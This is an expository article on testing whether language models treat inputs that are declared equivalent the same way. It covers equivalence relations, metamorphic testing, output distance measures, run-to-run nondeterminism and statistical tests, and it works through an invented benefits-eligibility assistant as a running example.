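# Testing whether a language model treats declared-equivalent inputs the same

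## What it means to declare two inputs equivalent

A declared equivalence is a stated rule that certain inputs count as the same for a given task. A hospital may decide that its software assistant should give the same advice for "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for one drug. A law may require an office to make the same decision on two applications that differ only in the applicants' names. In conventional software, a programmer can often build such a rule in, for example by converting both drug names to one code before any other step. A large language model works from the words themselves, and nobody can tell from its code whether two wordings will lead to the same answer. People who rely on the rule therefore have to test the model by giving it inputs that the rule treats as the same and comparing the outputs.

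### The model as a function

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as words, parts of words and punctuation marks. In the definition that *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) uses, a language model is a probability distribution over complete strings. The model builds this distribution from left to right. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and to a symbol that ends the text, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the steps. For an input x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ:

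p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) · p(end | x, y)

The course notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) point out that most papers write down this product but leave open whether it is a probability distribution over finite strings. A model that gave the end symbol a probability of zero at every step would never finish, so every finite output would have probability zero. Deployed systems usually avoid this problem by capping output length.

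For a tester, the model is a function f that maps an input string x to a distribution f(x) over output strings. A user sees one draw from f(x) at a time, so the same input may give different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable token, so the same input should in theory always give the same output.

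In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported an experiment in which researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model. They got 80 different completions. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, but at the next token they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. When two tokens nearly tie for first place, the rounding difference can change which one the model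 picks. When the researchers fixed the order of addition regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Batching is only one reason identical inputs can produce different outputs. Servers also store intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse, sending requests one at a time to rule out batching. Repeated runs without reuse matched in every token in all ten configurations, but when reuse was on, the output of a 7-billion-parameter model with weights compressed to four bits diverged from the output computed without reuse in 82.5 percent of multi-step tasks. A provider may also replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) observes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation for tokens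 with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant variation for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So if two differently worded inputs produce different outputs, that alone does not show that the wording caused the difference.

### Equivalence, invariance and equivariance

In mathematics, a relation ~ between inputs is an equivalence relation if it is reflexive (x ~ x), symmetric (if x ~ x′, then x′ ~ x) and transitive (if x ~ x′ and x′ ~ x″, then x ~ x″). The equivalence class of x, written [x], is the set of all inputs equivalent to x. Each input belongs to exactly one class.

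An equivalence relation must be transitive, but everyday notions of "similar" texts often aren't. For example, "differs by at most one letter" is reflexive and symmetric. It links "cat" to "cot", "cot" to "dot", and "dot" to "dog", yet "cat" and "dog" differ in all three letters. Anyone who declares the inputs at each step equivalent also declares every pair in the chain equivalent, including pairs that nobody has compared.

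A model is invariant under the declaration if f(x) = f(x′) for all equivalent x and x′. If f stands for the full distribution over strings, the model must produce every possible wording of its answer with the same probability for both inputs, which few applications need. Usually the same answer in any wording is enough, but this requires a second equivalence relation, on outputs. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) define both relations in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. They sort prompts into classes [x] and answers into classes [y], so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as one answer, and describe the model by the probability that a sampled answer falls into a given class.

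Testers reach the members of an equivalence class through rewrites. A rewrite g turns an input x into another input, g·x, that is meant to be in the same class. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2020) covers the case in which the rewrites form a group, which means, among other things, that applying one rewrite after another is also a rewrite in the group and that each can be undone. The orbit of x is then every input reachable from it, and a function f is invariant if f(g·x) = f(x) for every g and x. Reordering a list fits this description exactly, since three items have six orderings and any of them can be rearranged into any other. Paraphrasing fits badly because repeated rewording may drift away from the original meaning.

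Lyle and colleagues also note that some researchers use "invariant" for outputs that change only a little. This looser property needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as the same treatment. It is also not transitive, because small permitted differences can add up along a chain of inputs to one that exceeds the tolerance.

Some rewrites should change the output in one specific way. A model whose output changes that way is equivariant, which is written f(g·x) = ρ(g)f(x), where g is the rewrite and ρ(g) is the change it should produce in the output. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, with the options A Sydney, B Canberra, C Perth and D Hobart, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.06 and 0.04. If the tester swaps the cities at B and D, an equivariant model gives A through D probabilities of 0.20, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.70, so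 each city keeps its probability and the most probable letter changes from B to D. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged.

A tester who reorders the options in a multiple-choice question and then compares the letters of the model's answers will get the result backwards. A model that always answers B would look perfectly stable, while one that keeps choosing Canberra after its letter changes would look erratic. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) therefore maps the letters back to the content of the options before counting changed answers.

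### What a declaration rests on

Before counting a difference in the model's responses as an error, a tester has to know that the two inputs are equivalent. How to check this depends on the basis for declaring them equivalent.

The strongest justification for declaring two inputs equivalent is a proof that they are. *FormInv* (2026), a method for testing mathematical reasoning, puts two statements in the same class if they are logically equivalent and have the same correct answer. A proof-checking program can confirm that the formal statements are equivalent, so the only thing left to check is whether the English sentences match them.

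Unicode, the standard for encoding text, lets a computer store "é" either as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and it defines the two as equivalent. To check whether two texts are equivalent, a tester runs both through a published conversion procedure and compares the results character by character.

When two inputs are declared equivalent because of a fact, such as two names referring to one drug, the tester needs a reference work, and the pair is only as reliable as that reference. The equivalence may also be only partial, because a brand name and a generic name may refer to the same active substance in different doses.

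When a legal or ethical rule declares two inputs equivalent, they may still carry different information. A name can hint at a person's gender or origin, and the rule requires the decision-maker to disregard the hint. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models towards consistency, grants that models are useful largely because they infer things about the user, and it asks for invariance to race, gender or social status only for some sets of prompts. The tester has to read the rule and check that the rewrite changed the protected attribute but nothing that may legitimately affect the decision, because comparing meanings cannot confirm that such a pair is equivalent.

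The last ground for declaring two inputs equivalent is a developer's or researcher's own choice. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) gives a written definition of equivalence for a single study. Two versions of a request are equivalent if they have the same intent and difficulty, if a typical safety-trained model would make the same decision to comply or refuse, and if a compliant answer would release the same content. Style is ignored. A general overview and a step-by-step procedure on the same subject are not equivalent, because they differ in difficulty. Someone has to judge whether each pair meets the definition, and careful judges may disagree. The study plans to use human auditors for this, but its pilot used a language model instead.

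Some declarations of equivalence rest on a scholarly theory, which is weaker support than a theorem. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) keeps a sentence fixed and adds surrounding text that should make no difference, according to a theory of conversation derived from the work of the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The added text made a difference in every model tested. A reader who rejects the theory can object that the text was informative, an objection that a proof of equivalence would rule out.

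Whatever the basis for declaring two inputs equivalent, they are equivalent only for a particular task. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, give the example of "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent". The two are equivalent for a system that labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative, but not for one that predicts a rating from one to five stars. Likewise, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" are interchangeable in a question about dosage, but not in one about which name American pharmacists use.

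Changing the order of words generally changes the meaning of a sentence, but *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) lists the options in a multiple-choice question, the facts in a long context and the premises of a deduction as things whose order should not matter. Texts can also be alike in different respects. To compare the internal workings of different models, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses five kinds of equivalence class, in which sentences share their meaning, their grammatical form, the relations they describe, their discourse context or the task they pose. "Sean thanked Ethan" and "Anna fired Danielle" have the same grammatical form but different meanings, so they would be useless as an equivalent pair in a test of meaning.

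### An invented example: the benefits assistant

In an invented example that later sections reuse, a benefits office has a language-model assistant that reads a short written case and answers ELIGIBLE or NOT ELIGIBLE. Under the office's rule, a person is eligible if they live alone, earn less than €1,500 a month and have less than €10,000 in savings. One case reads: "Applicant: Maria Keller. Lives alone. Earns €1,200 a month. Has €4,000 in savings." The office declares three equivalences.

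| Equivalence | Example of a rewrite | Ground | Check of a pair | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the facts | Savings before income | Logic: three conditions joined by "and" give the same result in any order | List the facts in each text and compare the lists | Words such as "since then", which depend on the previous sentence |
| Format of a sum of money | "€1,200" becomes "EUR 1200" | The office's data-entry standard, which permits four formats | Convert both to a currency and a number | "1.200", which means twelve hundred in German usage and just over one in English |
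| Applicant's name | Maria Keller becomes Amina Yusuf | Equal-treatment law | Confirm that only the name differs | A surname that also belongs to a landlord or relative in the case |

The equivalence class of this one case contains 6 × 4 × 50 = 1,200 texts, from six orders, four formats (the same one for both sums) and fifty names. Equivalence is transitive, so the office has committed itself to the same verdict on all of them, including those that differ in order, format and name at once.

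### From metamorphic testing to a five-part test

Software engineers developed the underlying method for programs whose answers are hard to check. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. Verifying that a route is the shortest is impractical, but a tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. If distances are the same in both directions, the two routes must have the same length. The routes themselves may differ, because two routes can tie for shortest, so declaring the inputs equivalent requires only the lengths to match.

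Their example of a program for solving linear equations has both of the properties defined above. Swapping two equations must leave the solution unchanged, which is invariance. Swapping two columns of coefficients must swap the corresponding two entries of the solution, which is equivariance. One faulty program in the report solves a system of three equations correctly but reports that no solution exists when two of the equations are swapped. The tester can detect this error without knowing the correct solution. The general method also covers relations other than equivalence. Zheng and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as any relation that must hold among several inputs and their outputs if the program is correct.

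Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to language in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language-processing systems. Its invariance tests make a change that should not matter, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a message to an airline, and check that the sentiment label stays the same. Its directional tests check that the output changes only in the expected direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message should not make the sentiment more positive, and the test fails if the score rises by more than 0.1. Neither kind of test needs labelled messages. CheckList also replaces place names in cases where the output should change. When the task is to decide whether two questions are duplicates, replacing the place name in only one of them should make the system answer that they are not.

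The programs of 1998 always gave the same output for the same input, so a single violation proved an error. With a language model, a violation may be due to chance. A test therefore needs five parts: a declaration, an input generator, an output distance, a repeat baseline and a decision rule. For the benefits assistant, the declaration consists of the three rules in the table and the office that issued them. The input generator produces the cases and their rewrites. A short script can write out all 1,200 versions of Maria Keller's case, but free paraphrases need an author and a check of each pair.

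The output distance is a number for how far apart two outputs are. The simplest version is 0 for the same verdict and 1 for different verdicts. A finer version compares the probability of ELIGIBLE, so probabilities of 0.93 and 0.58 are 0.35 apart even though the verdict is the same. The repeat baseline is the difference between outputs when the identical input is run again. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) include such a run, which they call an "identity control", in their measurements of batching. No tokens changed in any valid run of this control, so they could attribute the changes they did see to batching.

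The decision rule sets out before the test what counts as a failure. It contains the tolerance and often a limit on the flip rate, the share of tested items on which a rewrite changes the model's decision. Suppose the assistant's verdict changes on 20 of 1,000 different cases in a plain rerun and on 90 when only the name is different. Randomness alone hardly explains the gap, and an office that had set its limit at the repeat baseline, here 2%, would conclude that the assistant fails on names. The rule should also include a sensitivity control, a pair of similar inputs that should receive different outputs, such as Maria Keller's case with an income of €1,200 and with €1,700. Without it, an assistant that answered NOT ELIGIBLE to every applicant would pass all three tests.

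## How to measure the difference between two outputs

The distance between two outputs has to be zero whenever they count as the same, so the tester has to declare a second equivalence relation, on outputs, before choosing a formula. The benefits office might decide that "ELIGIBLE", "Eligible." and "The applicant is eligible" are the same verdict.

If y ≈ y′ means that two outputs count as the same, then d(y, y′) = 0 whenever y ≈ y′. The distance should also be above zero for all other pairs, because otherwise a formula that always returned zero would qualify. Which outputs are declared the same depends on the task, as it does for inputs. Two letters with the same verdict and different reasons are the same output if a clerk reads only the verdict, but different outputs if the applicant receives the letter and can appeal against the reasons.

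### Comparing strings and labels

The simplest distance is exact match, which is 0 if two strings are identical and 1 otherwise. It is the right choice for checking whether a server reproduces its own output, or for a field that allows only one spelling. For other outputs it is too strict, because it counts even a missing full stop as a difference.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It suits tasks such as transcription, where every wrong character is an error, but it measures differences in meaning poorly. Turning "ELIGIBLE" into "NOT ELIGIBLE" takes four insertions, counting the space, while turning it into "Eligible" takes seven substitutions. By this measure, the opposite verdict is closer to the original than the same verdict with different capitalization.

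When a task has a fixed set of answers, testers usually extract a label from each output and compare the labels. The extraction program can introduce errors. For example, a program that searches for "ELIGIBLE" will also find it in "NOT ELIGIBLE" and give opposite verdicts the same label. Outputs without a recognisable verdict need their own label, because dropping them would hide cases where a rewritten input makes the model refuse to answer.

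Agreement between labels, which is one minus the flip rate, can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose the assistant approves 50 of 1,000 applicants on the original wording and 50 on the rewritten one, but only 5 people are in both groups. The labels agree in 910 cases, yet nine out of ten people whom the assistant approved the first time have lost their approval. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce:

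κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.910, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two sets of labels were unrelated, 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore about 0.05, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the assistant had approved half the applicants each time and changed the same number of verdicts, kappa would have been 0.82. A tester should report the flip rate alongside kappa, since 90 people are affected in both cases. Kappa is undefined when every output has the same label, because the formula divides zero by zero.

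### Comparing answer probabilities

A label doesn't show how close a decision was. If the provider returns token probabilities, a tester can add up the probabilities of all wordings that count as the same answer, then compare the distributions over answers for the two inputs. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final verdict depends on that reasoning, so the tester has to sample many complete outputs and count the verdicts.

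Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all answers a:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability between the two outputs for any answer or group of answers. When there are only two possible answers, one of them ELIGIBLE, it is the difference between the two probabilities of ELIGIBLE. It suits most uses because it is easy to interpret. Its weakness is that it treats a rise from 0 to 0.01 the same as a rise from 0.50 to 0.51, although the first may mean that a dangerous answer has become possible.

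The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence responds strongly to such rare answers:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

It is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if Q gives zero probability to an answer that P allows. When a tester estimates the probabilities from samples, one answer that appears only in the first set is enough to cause this. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

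JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. However, its units are hard to interpret when setting a tolerance.

The following table shows these measures for two applicants. A rewrite lowers the probability of ELIGIBLE from 0.55 to 0.45 for the first applicant and from 0.95 to 0.60 for the second.

| Measure | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.95 to 0.60 |
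|---|---|---|
| Most probable verdict | Changes | Stays ELIGIBLE |
| Total variation | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| KL divergence, original from rewrite | 0.020 | 0.333 |
| KL divergence, rewrite from original | 0.020 | 0.556 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.005 | 0.097 |
| Two runs of the original disagree | 49.5% | 9.5% |
| Two runs of the rewrite disagree | 49.5% | 48% |
| One run of each disagree | 50.5% | 41% |

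Every divergence in the table is larger for the second applicant, but only the first applicant's most probable verdict changes. Which difference matters more depends on how the office runs the assistant. At temperature 0, the wording changes only the first applicant's verdict. If the office samples from these probabilities, the second applicant's chance of approval falls by 35 percentage points and the first's by 10.

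### Comparing free text

A letter or a piece of advice has no short list of possible answers. One way to compare such texts is through embeddings. An embedding is a vector of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, where e(y) is the embedding of y:

s(y, y′) = e(y) · e(y′) / (‖e(y)‖ ‖e(y′)‖)

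The distance is then 1 − s. It takes little computation and suits long answers that may differ in many small ways. But two wordings of the same message rarely have a distance of exactly zero, so the tester has to choose a tolerance. Two long letters that differ only in the word "not" may also be very close. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar note in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) that cosine similarity also fails the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Testers therefore cannot bound the distance across a chain of rewrites by adding up the steps.

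Two-way entailment handles the word "not" better. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two outputs are at distance 0 if each entails the other, and at distance 1 otherwise. A trained classifier or a language model judges each direction. The method suits short factual answers, provided that the classifier is also given the question, since "Canberra" by itself is not a statement. Outputs that differ only in added detail are at distance 1, because "Eligible from 1 March" entails "Eligible" but not the reverse. The output declaration must therefore specify whether the date matters. A classifier may also judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A equivalent to C, in which case its decisions do not form equivalence classes.

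A tester can also ask a language model whether the two outputs count as the same. This is the most flexible method, because the tester can include the output declaration in the instructions, for example that dates matter and tone does not. But the judge is also a language model, so its decisions can depend on how the instructions are worded. Before relying on it, the tester should compare a sample of its decisions with people's and present each pair in both orders.

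### The repeat baseline

The last three rows of the table show why raw disagreement means little without a repeat baseline. For the first applicant, two runs of the same input disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5%. A run of the original and a run of the rewrite disagree with probability 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5%. Over 1,000 such cases, a tester who ran each version once would find about 505 changed verdicts, compared with about 495 from running the same version twice.

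In general, if the probability of ELIGIBLE is p for the original and q for the rewrite, disagreement between the two exceeds the average of their repeat baselines by (p − q)². This excess is 0.01 for the first applicant and 0.1225 for the second. The tester needs both baselines because disagreement between the two can be above one baseline and below the other. For the second applicant it is 41%, while the baseline is 9.5% for the original and 48% for the rewrite.

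Comparing verdict counts makes better use of the same runs than comparing the runs in pairs, but it also needs a baseline. If a tester runs the first applicant's original text in two sets of 100, the estimated total variation between the sets will average about 0.06, although the true value is zero. Detecting the real shift from 0.55 to 0.45 four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 390 runs of each version.

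Much of this variation comes from random sampling, and fixing the random seed removes that part. The effect of batching on rounding remains even at temperature 0. According to *LLM-42* (2026), small rounding errors pass through the model's layers and into later tokens. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adds that a server's calculations may be repeatable for any one batch, in which case the variation comes from which batch a request joins. That depends on how many other people are using the service, and Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), names this changing load as the primary cause. Servers without graphics processors have the same problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which the outputs of reasoning models at temperature 0 also changed with the number and type of graphics processors and the numerical precision.

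*Beyond Reproducibility* also explains why probabilities in the middle of the range vary most. The researchers ran exam questions 50 times each on models of up to 12 billion parameters, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The model's raw scores varied by similar amounts for all tokens, but the formula that converts scores into probabilities shrinks the variation near 0 and 1. With two possible answers, a shift of 0.1 in the difference between their scores moves a probability of 0.55 to 0.575, but one of 0.99 only to 0.991. The variation grew with batch size and hardly depended on model size. The study suggests that a tester might use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how much they would vary between runs, though its experiments covered only English prompts,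 one graphics processor at a time and one numerical format.

Providers can remove the effect of batching, but this lowers the server's throughput. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines' original method lowered it by about 61.5%, and the team behind the server software SGLang later cut the loss to about 34%. In *LLM-42*, the server instead checks its output and redoes the inconsistent parts only for requests that need repeatable results. Customers of a commercial service usually cannot choose these options, so they have to measure the variation.

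A tester runs the original and the rewrite several times each, in random order, over the same period and with the same settings. If all the originals ran on Monday and all the rewrites on Tuesday, a busier server or an unannounced model update could look like an effect of the wording. Stored intermediate results can also distort the comparison, because an exact repeat is more likely to reuse them than a rewrite that differs from the first word onward. If the service allows it, the tester should turn off this reuse for both. If a model judges the outputs, the tester also needs a baseline for how much its judgments vary when the same input is repeated. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty list judging by language models among the procedures that rely on the false assumption that identical inputs give identical outputs at temperature 0.

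### A permutation test for free text

Rauba and colleagues combine embeddings and a repeat baseline in one statistical test. It requires only that the tester can sample outputs. For an input x and a rewrite x′, it has four steps:

1. Draw k outputs from x and k from x′.
2. Embed every output and compute cosine similarities. The similarities between pairs of outputs from x form the repeat baseline, P₀. The similarities between an output from x and one from x′ form P₁. With k = 20, P₀ has 190 values and P₁ has 400.
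3. Compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between P₀ and P₁. This is the effect size, T.
4. Pool all 2k outputs, split them at random into two groups of k, and compute the effect size again. Repeat this B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of random splits with an effect size of at least T) / (1 + B).

If the wording has no effect, it does not matter which outputs came from x and which from x′, and T should look like a typical result of a random split. A small p-value means that few random splits produced a difference that large. The tester has to make these splits by shuffling the outputs themselves. An earlier version of the method, presented in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), shuffled the similarity scores instead, but each output contributes to many scores, so the scores are correlated and not interchangeable. A tester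 who tries m rewrites also has to lower the p-value threshold, for instance from 0.05 to 0.05/m, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

In one experiment, the researchers put a role instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and roles such as comedian or child to alter them. With GPT-4, already an old model by then, no medical role had a significant effect, while two of the four other roles did. The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values, since "doctor" scored a non-significant 0.22 and "comedian" a significant 0.32. An effect size computed from a limited number of outputs is above zero even when nothing has changed, so setting a fixed tolerance would also require measuring the effect size between repeated runs of the same prompt.

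Their second experiment included sensitivity controls. The researchers changed details of invented patients that should not affect advice on heart disease, such as the name, and details that should, such as cholesterol or diabetes. They counted how often the test reported a change for each kind of detail. Phi-3 came out best when they allowed a 1% false alarm rate, and Mistral-7B came out best at 5%.

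The test can miss a change in the outputs because it compares P₀ with P₁ but leaves out the similarities among the outputs from x′. If the output is only a verdict, the share of matching pairs in P₀ exceeds the share in P₁ by (2p − 1)(p − q). For the first applicant in the benefits example, the shares are 50.5% and 49.5%, so there is very little difference to detect. If p is exactly 0.5, the difference is zero whatever q is, and the test would have no power even against a rewrite that made every verdict ELIGIBLE. Comparing the counts of verdicts directly would reveal that change. For free text, a tester can include the similarities among the outputs from x′ as a second baseline.

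The test also depends on the embeddings. Rauba and colleagues assume that distances between embeddings match human judgements of similarity up to a change of scale. They do not check this against human ratings, but their comparison of four embedding models gives reason to doubt it. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with OpenAI's ada-002, but all four did with the other three models. The order of the roles also changed. "Robot from the future" scored above every medical role with ada-002 but below three of them with the Jasper embedding model.

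The researchers stress that the child and comedian roles had large effects with all four embedding models, and the choice of model may not matter much for changes that drastic. But a test of equivalent inputs has to judge small effects, and for those the result depended on the embedding model. If distances in all four models followed human judgement, the models should rank pairs of outputs in nearly the same order, and such reversals would be hard to explain except by chance. Before using the method, a tester should therefore have people label some pairs of outputs as the same or different, including pairs that differ in one decisive word or number, and check whether the embedding distance separates the two groups.

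### When the scoring method creates the difference

A poor measure of output distance can make a stable model look erratic. Many researchers had reported that small changes in a prompt's wording strongly affect test scores. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this effect came from the scoring. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, putting the questions in twelve templates each. For multiple-choice questions, the templates differed in instruction wording and option labels, such as letters or numbers.

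The researchers scored the results in two ways. The older, rigid methods varied by benchmark. For multiple-choice questions, a program compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options. For questions about stories, a program counted the words that the response shared with the reference answer, so "Fifty years" earned only half the credit against "50 years". In the newer method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the reference answer and the written response, and decided whether the response matched the reference answer.

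To measure stability, Hua and colleagues ranked the models by accuracy under each template and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and K is the number of models. A ρ of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means the order is reversed. For four openly available models, the average ρ over all pairs of templates was higher with the judge than with rigid scoring. It rose from 0.31 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. With only four models the measure is coarse, since swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge also varied less across templates with the judge. Under rigid scoring it ranged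 from 0.25 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.28, while with the judge the standard deviation was 0.005.

So on these benchmarks, rigid scoring produced much of the apparent sensitivity. Results on mathematics problems support this, because there the older method already used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. Newer models alone do not explain the improvement, because the judge also reduced the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 0.14 to 0.02.

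Some earlier findings of prompt sensitivity still hold despite these results. In the multiple-choice tests, one method measured the probabilities of the options and the other measured the written answer. The probabilities did change with the template, which matters for any application that reads them directly. Accuracy can also stay the same while the answers change. Two templates that are each 90% accurate may give different answers on as many as 20% of the questions, if they fail on entirely different questions.

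The human check in the same study shows that some answers did change. Three students judged 600 answers from each benchmark, covering 50 questions in all twelve templates. Their majority decisions agreed well with the judge overall (kappa 0.92), but less well on the story questions (0.67). Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions (52% on GPQA Diamond), and the other 27% were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. These figures don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Hua and colleagues treated temperature 0 as deterministic and reported no repeat baseline, so we can't tell how many of these changes a plain rerun would also have produced. Their multiple-choice templates also didn't change the content of the questions, so earlier results on other kinds of rewrite have to be judged separately.

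### Why internal states are the wrong criterion

A language model computes a vector of numbers for each token in a text. The final vector for the last token, called the internal state here, determines the probabilities of the next token. A tester can read these vectors if the model is openly available. In practice, any two different texts produce different internal states, so every model would fail a test that required equivalent inputs to produce identical ones.

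Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a standard model, different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token with probability one. They treat the squared distance between the states for two prompts as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (roughly, a power series describes it around every point), so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values with no volume. The researchers construct a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states, which shows that the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial parameters therefore avoid the zero set with probability one, and the researchers prove that the parameters still avoid it after any finite number of ordinary training steps.

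The researchers also looked for exceptions in trained models by comparing the internal states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that were the same. Someone could build an exception on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same initial vector. The theorem also does not cover models with parameters rounded to a few bits, although tests on several such models found no identical states either. The states preserve so much detail that the researchers' algorithm recovered the exact text of all 100 test prompts from the internal states of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model.

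A model's internal states for "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" will differ even if it always gives the same advice for both. The difference shows only that the model received two different texts. Even identical texts may not produce identical states, because a different batch shape can slightly change the internal numbers for the same input, as *Same Probe, Different Numbers* explains.

Similar outputs do not guarantee even similar internal states. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about two models that receive the same inputs. The KL divergence between the models' output distributions can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation turns the internal vectors of one into those of the other. In their construction, both models assign the highest probability to the same answer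 for each input but arrange their internal vectors differently. Scaling up the vectors that represent the answers makes both models put nearly all their probability on that answer, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the internal vectors stay as different as before.

The theorem does not cover two inputs to one model, but something similar can happen in that case because the formula for turning scores into probabilities is the same. Suppose the internal state for one wording puts the score of ELIGIBLE 5 points above that of NOT ELIGIBLE, and the state for another wording puts it 10 points above. The probabilities of ELIGIBLE are 0.9933 and 0.99995, so the total variation is below 0.01 even though the gap in scores has doubled. When the two scores are nearly tied, a much smaller change in the state can reverse the verdict.

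## What can be proved or fully enumerated, and what a sample leaves open

One pair of inputs can prove that a model breaks a declared equivalence, but matching outputs prove that the model is invariant only if the tested pairs cover the whole equivalence class. Suppose the benefits assistant is deterministic, and it answers ELIGIBLE to Maria Keller's case but NOT ELIGIBLE to the version that lists her savings before her income. If the two texts are equivalent, the assistant is not invariant, whatever it does on other inputs. If the verdicts had matched, the office would know only that these two texts get the same verdict.

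Keller's class has 1,200 members, so the office can run them all. Because equality is transitive, it can compare each verdict with the first instead of comparing all 719,400 pairs. If every verdict matches, that proves invariance for Keller's case but not for an applicant with other figures, and the number of possible inputs soon rules out checking every class. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that checking a symmetry on every input is intractable even for black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such images, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need some 40 trillion years.

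If the model samples its answers, getting different answers to one pair of equivalent inputs doesn't prove that the model treats them differently, because its answer can also change when the same input is repeated. The tester has to read the answer probabilities directly or compare how often answers differ between equivalent inputs with how often they differ between repeats of the same input.

### Why text has no shortcut through small changes

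An image can be rotated by any angle, so nobody can try every rotation. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, avoid the problem by measuring how fast a model's output changes as a rotation begins. If gₜ rotates an image by the angle t, the Lie derivative of the model f at the image x is

L f(x) = d/dt [ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ f(gₜ·x)] at t = 0

The factor ρ(gₜ)⁻¹ undoes the rotation in the output, which matters if the output is an image. For a label such as "cat", there is nothing to undo, and the derivative is the rate at which the label's score changes. Gruver and colleagues define the local equivariance error as the squared size of this derivative, averaged over a set of images and divided by the number of output values.

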